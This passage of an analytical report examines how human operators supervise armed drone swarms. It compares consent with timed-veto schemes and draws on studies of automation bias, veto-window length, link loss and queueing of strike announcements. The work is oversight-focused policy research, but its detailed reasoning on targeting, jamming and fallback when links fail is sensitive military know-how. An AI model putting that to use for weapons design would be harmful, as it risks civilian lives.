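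When the busier mission overwhelmed them, some operators gave up on one or more drones and concentrated on the others. One attended to only two drones at a time and missed three targets. Others tried to keep control of all four drones. One of them left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing, sent another through a danger area and missed six targets. He recovered only after sending two drones home. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators did better when they temporarily concentrated on fewer drones.

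Ignoring some drones is a sensible way to cope when an ignored drone does nothing. Under a timed veto, it would leave some attacks unsupervised, and an operator who ignored half of a swarm could still feel in control while working carefully on the other half.

### Why results on consent conflict

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) did include consent in the strict sense, in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Their participants searched for targets with up to four simulated vehicles, under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent produced the best performance and the best awareness of the situation. But Ruff and other colleagues found no difference in a 2004 follow-up.

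The MIT result has little in common with the 2002 finding, although it also seems to contradict it. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active version as a form of consent, and it had the worst performance score. In that version, the computer highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested delaying some of the targets. Operators became absorbed in rearranging the schedule far ahead. They kept asking for delays when approval had become very unlikely, and neglected drones that needed them immediately. This is evidence against a distracting planning tool, but only weak evidence on whether a person should approve each shot. The active group tied for the best result on wrong strikes.

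The choice of what to measure also affects which scheme looks better. At MIT, for example, a timed veto did better on targets destroyed but worse on wrong strikes. If researchers combine the two into a single score, the result depends on how much weight they give each. Cummings and Mitchell criticise Ruff's studies for applying one level of automation to everything from flying the vehicles to managing the mission. This makes it hard to tell whether a benefit came from how people approved attacks or from the help they had with another task.

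The experiments show that the benefit of consent over a veto depends on what people must approve and whether they can judge it. The experiments therefore do not establish that consent is better in general.

### How people approve things they have not understood

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested management by consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while air traffic controllers sent instructions and the automated flight systems proposed actions that needed the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a planted conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out a reasonable instruction in the wrong way. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and so did not stop the proposed action. They were worst at spotting faults in how the automation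 carried out an instruction, and most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected.

Olson, who was also a US Air Force major, explains why in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001). Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, so they are unlikely to notice an extra action they have no reason to look for. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway, and pilots often miss the deletion. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

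An operator supervising a swarm could make the same mistake. Suppose the screen shows a planned attack on a truck, and the operator checks only that the truck is there and looks military. If the software has also switched to a larger warhead or moved the point of impact towards a house, the operator may well approve the attack. Requiring consent lets operators take as long as they want, but they still have to know what to look for.

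The risk increases when the machine recommends an answer. In Cummings and Guerlain, *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, 64 engineering students chose which in-flight Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect to a newly discovered target. Each student did the task once with a bare printed grid of missiles and targets, and once with circles on the grid that ranked three candidate missiles by fit. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was wrong because the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account.

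The rankings made students significantly faster but not more accurate overall. Students who received a wrong recommendation gave significantly more wrong answers than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024), but the two groups took about the same time. Many of those given a wrong recommendation may never have noticed the conflict, since people who notice a contradiction usually slow down to resolve it. Each student had only one trial with the rankings, on paper. Cummings and Guerlain write that the accuracy results do not establish cause and effect, but they were concerned enough to drop the rankings from the next prototype, in which the computer listed the missiles that could reach a target and left the choice to the operator.

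Cummings and Guerlain also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots handling ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. An operator with such an aid is therefore least reliable when the aid is wrong, which is when a veto is supposed to catch the error.

### Time pressure and the appeal of letting the machine act

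Time pressure makes people use automation more often, but the evidence that this leads to worse decisions is mixed. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked participants, mostly MIT students, to match missiles to missions, and analysed the results of 16 of them. Participants could work by hand or use a program that produced an acceptable but usually imperfect plan. They had five minutes, but in one of the two versions of the task, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

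Under time pressure, the odds that people called on the program more often were twice as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor the sequences of steps people used to solve the problem changed significantly. The person who did best under pressure accepted the program's plan as good enough, then reassigned a pair of missiles.

Relying on a machine under pressure can therefore be the right choice, at least when its answers never break the hard rules, as was true of this program. A swarm's target recognition comes with no such guarantee. Several participants also said afterwards that they should have used the program after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Operators in an emergency could likewise fail to think of a veto button, particularly if they have hardly ever practised using it.

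Pilots' preferences also shift under pressure. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most respondents strongly preferred consent, chiefly because it kept them in control. They were more willing to accept management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78 per cent of them at some point. Management by exception makes sense for a minor task that the pilot has no time to deal with. A wrong strike is serious, but operators would still be short of time and heavily loaded, and both pressures would make a timed veto more attractive when they are least able to use it.

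### Bias, complacency and the default

Researchers often use "automation bias" and "complacency" for the same behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues apply both terms to operators who let the computer fire on withdrawn targets. Distinguishing the two helps when studying a veto window, because they lower the catch rate in different ways. Complacent operators check too little because the machine seems to be doing well, so they are less likely to review a wrong engagement at all. Operators with automation bias look at the engagement but believe the machine, so they are less likely to recognise the error.

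How much damage each of these does depends on the default, which is what happens if the operator does nothing. In the earlier scenario of 20 announcements, the operator reviews 15 per cent of them in 30 seconds and recognises 80 per cent of the wrong engagements among those reviewed. If no veto arrives too late, 88 per cent of the wrong engagements go ahead under a timed veto (1 − 0.15 × 0.8). If the weapon requires consent, only 3 per cent go ahead in that time (0.15 × 0.2), because everything the operator has not reviewed is still waiting. This rises to 20 per cent if the operator continues until all 20 are reviewed.

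Suppose that automation bias cuts the operator's recognition of wrong engagements from 80 to 30 per cent. The timed veto then lets through about 96 per cent of them. Consent lets through about 11 per cent in the first 30 seconds, but 70 per cent once the operator has reviewed everything. Consent therefore protects well while the operator has not yet looked, poorly when the operator looks and believes the machine, and not at all when the operator approves everything unseen. All of these percentages are illustrative.

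A default determines what happens when people don't decide, and it may also influence what they do decide. An operator who doubts an announced attack can let the countdown run without doing anything, but must act to stop the attack and will be responsible for having stopped it if the target turns out to be real. The MIT veto group's reluctance to interfere with the computer's firing is consistent with this influence, but the experiment's results could also reflect complacency or bias. Someone who let a veto box expire may have missed it, trusted the computer, or had doubts and held back. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record what the operator looked at and ask about doubts immediately afterwards.

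The way researchers classify mistakes can also hide the difference. Mitchell and colleagues count every wrong strike as an error of commission, meaning a wrong action. That describes the manual group, whose members pressed the button, but the human error in the veto group was one of omission, a failure to act when necessary. Olson observes that as automation took over control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in. A military that changes from consent to a timed veto should expect the same change in its operators' mistakes, and an error-reporting system that records only wrong button presses would miss most of them.

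### From simulators to real swarms

Nobody in these experiments supervised a real swarm or a real weapon. Most participants in the weapons studies were students or young officers with at most a couple of hours' training. More experienced people might do better, but they might also become more complacent, since someone who has watched a machine get a thousand cases right has more reason to trust it with the next one.

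Porat and colleagues studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. In their first study, five reservists with four to seven years' experience checked several drones for faults in such things as engines and communications. At first they checked one drone at a time, comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per drone, and they found handling five drones exhausting within an hour. When the researchers showed all the drones together and had the software flag unusual values, the time per drone fell to two minutes and stayed the same when the number of drones doubled to ten.

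Across their series of studies, Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones but can control the mission and cameras of only three. An operator can check whether an engine is too hot by glancing at a coloured marker, but must work out what is happening in the camera picture to judge whether a target is lawful. A veto operator does not have to steer the camera, so the limit may be higher than three, but 15 is not a safe estimate for that kind of judgment. In most conditions, teams did better than one person handling the same number of drones. One person did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend effort coordinating. A swarm attacking one convoy fits that exception, so splitting its announcements among several operators might help less than it would on a scattered mission.

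The MIT drones also worked independently of one another. They did not share a map or start 20 countdowns together, so the experiment can't show what operators do when many announcements are wrong for the same reason. The live test at Camp Blanding used several real drones at once, but its operator authorised the strikes, so it did not test a timed veto.

A direct test would give trained operators identical announcements, some with planted errors, and the same time to judge them. It would change only what happens if an operator stays silent. The test could use real drones with dummy weapons. Researchers would need a few hundred planted errors, which is manageable if each operator works through several sessions. In some sessions, researchers should plant errors one by one. In others, they should repeat one error across the whole swarm, as a mislabelled map would.

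## How long should the window be for one engagement?

The veto window has to be long enough for the operator to judge the target before the drone attacks, but if it is too long, the target may be gone. The simplest case is an operator who receives one announcement and has nothing else to do. An operator who receives several announcements at once needs more time.

### The five-second proposal

The window has to be long enough for the operator to notice the announcement, understand what the picture shows, decide whether the engagement is wrong and press the button. It also has to leave time for the radio to carry the veto to the drone.

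In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement itself. The minimum would apply to attacks on people, vehicles and ships when time is not critical, and commanders could waive it for operational reasons. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets and has only milliseconds to react. The armed forces could require longer delays where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

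Viteznik bases the number on three thresholds. Below about three seconds, she writes, people cannot gain even minimal awareness of a situation. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, but little after that. At about ten seconds, delay starts to do harm. She also says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, although the official inquiry put it at about one minute.

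Her proposal does not distinguish between consent and a timed veto, but the five-second rule affects them differently. If the weapon needs consent, the rule stops an operator from approving a strike instantly, and the operator can still take as long as necessary. Under a timed veto, a weapon could comply by attacking five seconds after the announcement, leaving the operator only five seconds to object.

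### What the driving studies measured

Viteznik takes her figures of three and seven seconds from research on drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. She does not name the studies, but the numbers match those in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). In that study, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat and lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own.

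Participants got little better at counting the cars after 7 seconds, or at placing them after 12, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In an earlier pilot, seven people pressed a key once they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was three. If Viteznik's lower threshold comes from that three-second minimum, it reflects the quickest response in a group of seven rather than what most people need.

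The clips also left out most of the steps in a veto. Participants stared at a cross for five seconds before each one, so they did not have to notice anything, and they had unlimited time to place the cars. The seven seconds covers only the simplest part of understanding. For the other steps, Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study by Gold and others in which drivers took an average of 0.5 seconds to look up after an alarm and 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

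In a later experiment, reported in *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car just ahead. They then had to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing, which took them about two seconds. In the dangerous situations, they chose poorly after one-second clips and correctly about 75 to 80 per cent of the time after clips of three to nine seconds. Watching for longer than three seconds helped little, probably because the cars that blocked an escape route became apparent only at the end.

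Extra seconds are therefore most useful when they bring new information, as they might have done for the crew that shot down the Tornado. A drone flying towards a target may take its most informative pictures last, when it is closest, and a window that closes early would exclude them.

People need longer when the danger is hidden. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues had drivers in a simulator do another task for over a minute without looking at the road. The drivers then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hazard that was not yet visible. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those who had four seconds. The gap closed only when drivers had at least eight seconds. An operator looking for a child behind a truck has a similar problem, so five seconds would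 probably be too short.

Average reaction times can make a short window look more generous than it is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking back control. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times end when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. A few drivers are also much slower than the rest. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, EE World reports.

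Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time suits everyone. The studies they reviewed recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) found that seven seconds, a common choice, was often too short in complex conditions. The experiment varied both traffic and mental workload.

Five seconds looks even shorter for judging a strike than for driving. Drivers usually have years of practice reading traffic and mainly need to know where the other cars are. A drone operator has to work out what an object is, who is near it and whether the law allows an attack. However, the operator can press one button whenever in doubt, while a driver has to choose a safe manoeuvre. Five seconds may be enough to see that an "armoured vehicle" is a tractor, but it is unlikely to be enough to tell whether the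 people around a real armoured vehicle are soldiers.

### The ten-second ceiling is about old data

Viteznik's upper threshold appears to come from a Canadian defence study, Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). In the study's second experiment, 24 people played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Human figures appeared one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could call up a map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots.

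The map was live in the first and last rounds. In the two rounds between, it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Participants still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friendly soldiers. Telling them about the delay made no difference.

The ten seconds was the age of the data, not the time participants had to think. Bryant and Smith call that number "somewhat arbitrary", and they did not analyse response times because they could not tell when a participant had first seen a figure. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to keep a veto window below ten seconds, but it does give a reason to keep the operator's picture live. If an announcement shows a still image and the window lasts 30 seconds, the operator could be judging a scene that is 30 seconds old, and a warning that the image is old may not help.

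### Evidence closer to a strike decision

A veto operator checks a machine's identification. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied a similar task in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants answered once on their own and again after seeing the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

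Longer viewing improved accuracy slightly. Averaged over both answers, it was 70.2 per cent after 2 seconds, 72.4 per cent after 5 and 73.7 per cent after 10. When the system was wrong, its verdict led many people to abandon a correct answer. Accuracy on those pairs fell from its initial level by 44 per cent after 2 seconds of viewing, 45 per cent after 5 and 31 per cent after 10. The differences between these falls could be due to chance, since the system made only two errors at each viewing time, but accuracy fell at all three. Extra time does not remove automation bias, so a designer should not assume that a long enough window will bring the catch rate close to 100 per cent.

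*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment in which people tried to identify a hostile ship. Those who took longer were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). This could be partly because careful people take longer and judge better.

Harder decisions can take much longer. In *Police Perfection*, Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020) played recordings of police and military emergencies to 96 senior British police officers with an average of 17 years' service. Each decision offered two unattractive options. After a recording ended, officers took an average of 22 seconds to say they were ready to decide, with times ranging from under 4 seconds to more than 100. They then took another 10 seconds on average to choose and 4.5 more to commit to the choice. Officers had no deadline, so they could probably have decided faster, and the researchers did not mark answers as right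 or wrong.

These studies allow a rough estimate of how long each step takes.

| Step | Drivers | Senior police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 seconds to look up | Not measured |
| Understanding | 7 seconds to count the cars | 22 seconds |
| Deciding | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Acting | 1 second | 4.5 seconds |
| Total before sending | 10.5 seconds | 36.5 seconds |

Adding averages from different experiments is crude, and a window equal to the average would still be too short for slower operators. Still, the totals suggest a minimum of more than ten seconds for an easy judgement and about 40 seconds for a hard one. Five seconds is defensible as a legal minimum that rules out instant attacks, but it is too short for a working veto, and manufacturers may well treat the legal minimum as the normal setting.

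### When waiting costs nothing

The upper limit depends on whether the window delays the attack. A drone that is 1 kilometre from its target and flies at 20 metres a second needs 50 seconds to get there. If the drone announces the engagement as it sets off, the operator can review it during the flight, and a window of up to 50 seconds doesn't delay the attack.

If a veto has to arrive five seconds before impact for the drone to turn away, the window is 45 seconds, which is enough for even the slower estimate above. A live picture should also improve as the camera gets closer.

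A drone circling 200 metres from the target has only ten seconds of flight. If the operator needs a 30-second window, the drone has to wait about 20 seconds before it starts its attack, plus a few more for the turning margin. The veto delays the strike only by that wait. Designers can often avoid the delay by having the drone report targets from further away, though the picture may at first be too poor for the operator to judge.

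### When the target may leave

When the drone is so close that the whole window is a delay, the share of targets that leave before the strike depends on how long targets usually stay. In a simple model, a target is equally likely to leave in any given second, however long it has already been there. If T is the average stay, the share still present after a window of W seconds is exp(−W/T). With an average stay of 60 seconds, 92 per cent of targets remain after 5 seconds, 85 per cent after 10, 61 per cent after 30 and 37 per cent after 60.

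A longer window therefore loses some legitimate targets but gives the operator more time to catch wrong ones. One formula for this trade-off is:

U(W) = exp(−W/T) × [(1 − q)V − q(1 − d(W))H]

U is the average net value of an announced engagement. V is the value of a right strike, H is the harm of a wrong one, q is the error rate and d(W) is the catch rate with a window of W seconds. The part in square brackets is the average value of an engagement whose target is still there. It adds up the right strikes and subtracts the wrong ones that the operator misses. Calling that part B(W), the slope of U is:

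U′(W) = exp(−W/T) × [qH × d′(W) − B(W)/T]

Here d′(W) is the rise in the catch rate from one more second. The best window is where the slope is zero, provided that B(W) is positive and the catch rate rises more and more slowly:

qH × d′(W) = B(W)/T

Each extra second of review prevents some harm, but some value is lost in that second because some targets leave. The operator should get more time as long as the harm prevented is greater than the value lost.

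To work through an example, suppose that 10 per cent of announcements are wrong (q = 0.1), a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a right strike does good (V = 1, H = 10), and targets stay 60 seconds on average. Suppose also that the operator catches nothing in the first three seconds, after which the catch rate rises towards a ceiling of 80 per cent:

d(W) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−(W − 3)/10))

These values are illustrative. With x = exp(−(W − 3)/10), d′(W) is 0.08x and B(W) is 0.7 − 0.8x. The condition becomes 0.08x = (0.7 − 0.8x)/60, so x = 0.125 and the best window is 3 + 10 × ln 8, or about 24 seconds.

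| Window | Catch rate | Net value per announcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.10 |
| 5 seconds | 15% | 0.04 |
| 10 seconds | 40% | 0.26 |
| 24 seconds | 70% | 0.40 |
| 30 seconds | 75% | 0.39 |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 0.26 |

Without a window, these strikes would do more harm than good. A five-second window makes them barely better than not attacking. Any window from 20 to 30 seconds gives at least 97 per cent of the best value, so the exact optimum matters little.

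The best window depends more on the assumptions about harm and how long targets stay. If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right strike does good, the best window rises to 34 seconds. At 45 times or more, no window makes the attacks worthwhile, because the operator misses at least a fifth of the wrong ones however long the window is. The best window falls to about 13 seconds if targets stay only 15 seconds on average, and rises to 39 seconds if they stay five minutes.

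### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the chance that the operator vetoes a right strike. Such mistakes would reduce the value of right strikes, and hurried operators might make more of them. The formula also counts a target that leaves as lost for good. The swarm may find it again, so the formula overstates the harm from delay in those cases. Delay can also do more harm than the formula includes, for instance when a rocket launcher fires during the countdown.

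Right and wrong targets may also leave at different rates. Soldiers take cover when they hear a drone, while a farmer may go on working. Suppose right targets stay for one minute on average and wrong ones for ten. If 10 per cent of targets were wrong at the time of the announcement, 21 per cent of those still there a minute later would be wrong. This is a reason to have the software check the target again just before the attack, however carefully the operator reviewed it at the start.

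The scene can change in other ways. A bus may pull up beside a truck that was alone when the operator decided not to object. The operator would miss this if the review ended early, so the operator or another person should keep watching until the last moment a veto can stop the strike.

The formula also faces a legal objection, because it puts civilian deaths and military gains on the same scale. If V is large enough, the formula gives a window that lets through many wrong strikes. The law of armed conflict does not allow attackers to offset a careless attack in one place with a valuable target in another. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and in case of doubt they must treat a person as a civilian.

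The rule of proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, does not justify the formula. It concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, and does not permit an attack on a civilian whom nobody bothered to identify. No weapon or person is free of error, so commanders still have to judge how much checking is feasible, and a calculation can inform that judgement but not settle it.

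A better use of the arithmetic is to set the required catch rate first and then find the shortest window that achieves it. In the example, a 70 per cent catch rate takes about 24 seconds and a 75 per cent rate takes 31. No window achieves 90 per cent, because the operator's recognition levels off at 80. If the law or the commander requires 90 per cent, the swarm needs better pictures, a more reliable classifier or a rule that it fires only with consent.

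### When a veto cannot reach the drone

A veto has no effect if it cannot reach the drone, whatever the operator's screen shows. Even a healthy link adds delay. If an announcement takes one second to reach the operator and a veto takes one second to return, a 30-second window leaves 28 seconds for the human steps. The countdown on the screen should end at the last moment when pressing the button can still stop the attack, which in this example is one second before the drone commits to it.

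Links also drop out. If one veto in five fails to get through, a catch rate of 70 per cent falls to 56 per cent. The operator's station can resend a veto until the drone confirms it, and a longer window leaves time for more attempts. Both help with short interruptions, but neither helps if jamming lasts until the attack.

Radio contact is often worst during the final approach, because trees, hills and buildings can block the signal once a drone descends. Drone makers have responded with software that can finish the attack alone. The Cipher Brief reports that most systems in Ukraine use autonomy for jobs such as final guidance and navigation through jamming, while a person still chooses or supervises the target. The same technology can keep a drone on course when nobody can call it off. If the link fails 15 seconds before impact on a 50-second approach, the operator has at most 35 seconds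 to veto the strike, and nobody can respond to anything that comes into the camera's view after that.

A single acknowledgement that the announcement reached the operator's station is not enough, because the link can fail a second later. A safer design has the station send a short signal every second until the window closes. The drone may then attack only if the signal continues throughout the window and the operator does not object. The designers must decide what the drone does if the signal stops.

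| If the link fails | A wrong engagement | A right engagement | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Goes ahead with no possible veto | Goes ahead | Little protection, but the human loses control |
| Hold and wait | Stops until the link returns | Waits, and may lose the target | Protection while the jamming and the drone's battery last |
| Return | Stops | Stops, though the drone may be able to try again | Protection from this attack |

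Proceeding with the strike when the link is lost is the most attractive option militarily, because otherwise an enemy could protect a target with a jammer. But it makes the human check weakest against the enemies best equipped to jam. A commander who chooses this option should assess the swarm as if it had no veto, and use it only where that would be acceptable, for example against warships far from civilian traffic.

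If a drone holds fire while the link is down, the operator can still veto the strike or let it go ahead later, but circling drains the battery and exposes the drone to fire. If targets stay for 60 seconds on average, a 30-second hold loses 39 per cent of them. Once the link returns, the drone should send a new picture and start a full new window. If it resumed the old countdown, an operator with 20 seconds left could be relying on a picture several minutes old.

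Returning gives up the target but may save the drone, which can fly back to where the link last worked and announce the engagement again. This is harder for a one-way drone. It may not be able to land safely with a live warhead, so its operators would need a place to ditch it away from people.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that the Pentagon's 2012 directive required a weapon to end an engagement or ask for further human input if it could not complete the engagement as its operators intended. Losing the veto link should therefore stop an attack that the operators meant to proceed only while a person could still object. But if they meant it to proceed unless a veto arrived, a designer could argue that continuing without the link was what they intended. The instructions loaded before launch should state which of the two applies.

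For attacks on vehicles or people, the drone should hold while it has enough battery and then return. This lets a jammer prevent some legitimate strikes. A force that cannot accept this can have an operator approve a specific target before the link fails and let the drone finish that attack alone. The operator would then have judged the target at least once, though nobody could stop the attack if a civilian arrived after the link failed.

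## What happens when many drones announce engagements at once?

A window of 24 or 40 seconds may be enough for an operator to judge a single announcement. When several arrive together, the operator still has to judge them one after another, but all the countdowns run at the same time.

### A burst of announcements

Suppose N announcements arrive at the same moment, each with a window of W seconds, and the operator needs s seconds to review one. The operator can finish at most W/s reviews, rounded down, before the windows close. In the earlier scenario, with a 30-second window and 10-second reviews, the operator can review at most three of the 20 announcements.

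The table shows the largest share of a burst that one operator can review. All the times and burst sizes are illustrative assumptions.

| Window | Review time | Reviews possible | Burst of 4 | Burst of 20 | Burst of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 | 100% | 30% | 6% |
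| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 | 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 120 seconds | 5 seconds | 24 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 120 seconds | 10 seconds | 12 | 100% | 60% | 12% |
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 | 100% | 20% | 4% |

An operator given two minutes can handle a burst of four announcements, but the window has to lengthen in proportion to the size of the swarm. An operator with two minutes to review 100 announcements gets through a smaller share of them (12 per cent) than one with 30 seconds to review 20. Reviewing all 100 would take nearly 17 minutes, and by then most vehicles on a road would have gone.

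### Three careful reviews or 20 glances

The operator could instead look at all 20 announcements for a second and a half each. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), Srivastava, Carli and colleagues worked out when that makes sense for a person with a fixed time T to make N identical yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a camera feed shows a certain feature. They assumed that the chance of a right answer after time t, f(t), follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off. They proved that the best plan is to divide the time equally among m of the decisions and ignore the rest, where m maximizes m × f(T/m).

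The catch-rate curve from the example of a single engagement has roughly this shape. On that curve the operator catches nothing in the first three seconds and 40 per cent of wrong engagements after ten, which is harsher than the 80 per cent recognition assumed in other examples. With 20 announcements and 30 seconds, the results are:

| Announcements reviewed | Time for each | Share of all wrong engagements caught |
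|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 3.7% |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 6.0% |
| 6 | 5 seconds | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1.5 seconds | 0% |

Three ten-second reviews are the best choice here and glancing at everything is the worst, but this depends on how accuracy rises with review time. Srivastava and colleagues note that equal time for every task is best if accuracy rises fastest at the start. Some errors, such as a target inside a friendly base, may well be obvious at a glance.

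In their model, an ignored task simply earns nothing, whereas an ignored announcement leads to an attack.

### A steady stream

Announcements may also arrive one at a time over hours, as a swarm searches an area. Engineers often include a measured average waiting time when they estimate how many robots one person can run. In one such formula, from *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), the number of robots is NT/(IT + WT) + 1, where NT is how long a robot can manage without attention, IT is how long the operator spends on it and WT is how long it waits. If a robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and needs ten seconds of attention, one person can run seven, but only four if each also waits ten seconds.

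An announcement that waits too long for a human to review it turns into an attack, so the average wait is not enough to assess a veto window. The mathematics of queues with time limits came partly from air defence. Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, studied customers who leave if nobody serves them within a fixed time. Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012) quotes his companion paper, in which the "customers" include attacking aircraft that stay within range of the guns for only a limited time.

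Suppose announcements arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the operator reviews them in the order they arrive. Review times average s seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The load, ρ = λs, is the average number of seconds of review work that arrive each second. An announcement goes unreviewed if the operator does not open it within τ seconds. In the example, τ is 20, because a ten-second review must start by then to finish within the 30-second window.

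To find the share that nobody opens, consider how long a new announcement would have to wait. This wait shrinks by one second every second and jumps whenever an announcement adds another review. Announcements that face a wait of more than τ add nothing, since they will expire first. Over a long period the wait must rise past any given level as often as it falls past it. If P is the share of time when the operator is free, that balance gives the wait a probability density of

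λP × exp(−(1 − ρ)x/s)

for waits x between 0 and τ. Beyond τ the density falls off as exp(−(x − τ)/s). Writing E for exp(−(1 − ρ)τ/s), the chance of a wait longer than τ comes to ρPE. The chances of no wait, a wait up to τ and a longer wait must add up to 1:

P × [1 + ρ(1 − E)/(1 − ρ) + ρE] = 1

This makes P equal to (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ²E), and so

share never reviewed = ρ(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρ²E)

When the load is exactly 1, the formula becomes 1/(2 + τ/s). With ten-second reviews, the shares are:

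| Window | One announcement per 20 seconds (load 0.5) | One per 10 seconds (load 1) | One per 5 seconds (load 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (τ = 0) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 30 seconds (τ = 20) | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 60 seconds (τ = 50) | 2% | 14% | 50% |
| 120 seconds (τ = 110) | 0.1% | 8% | 50% |

At a load of 0.5, the operator has nothing to review 55 per cent of the time, but a tenth of the announcements still expire unopened with a 30-second window because random arrivals sometimes bunch together. A longer window fixes this. It barely helps at a load of 2, because twice as much work arrives as one person can do, so half of it goes undone however long the window is.

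An overloaded operator may not realise how many attacks are going ahead unreviewed. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) describes the general effect, in which waiting affects which customers stay, and this in turn changes the wait for later arrivals. Just as callers hanging up keeps a call centre's queue short, drones attacking keeps the queue short under a timed veto. The operator could see only a few open announcements at any moment while half of all attacks went unreviewed.

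The formula also counts a review as successful if it starts in time, even if it finishes too late. Barrer distinguished this from the case where customers leave at the deadline even while being served, as happens in a veto window. At a load of 1 with a 30-second window, 25 per cent of announcements are never opened and another 9 per cent are still under review when the window closes, so 34 per cent do not get a finished review.

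The total falls to 25 per cent if the operator opens any unexpired announcement and drops it as soon as its window closes. The share is then 1/(1 + W/s) at a load of 1. Daley's *Single-Server Queueing Systems with Uniformly Limited Queueing Time* solves this kind of queue for a wider range of service times, and its results agree with Barrer's. A veto screen should therefore remove an announcement once a veto can no longer stop the attack, so that the operator does not spend time on it.

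### What the arithmetic leaves out

Random arrivals are an optimistic assumption for a swarm. Twenty announcements every 400 seconds average one per 20 seconds, a load of only 0.5. The operator misses about 10 per cent if they arrive independently, but 85 per cent if all 20 arrive together. A military that reports only the average number of announcements per hour would hide this difference.

Moving between announcements also takes time. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, includes a "switching time" for the operator to take in the state of the vehicles and select one. If switching adds two seconds to each ten-second review, the operator in the burst finishes two reviews instead of three. In the stream with one announcement every ten seconds, the share of announcements left unopened rises from 25 to 34 per cent. Operators may also fail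 to notice an announcement, and such lapses caused most of the waiting in the MIT experiment.

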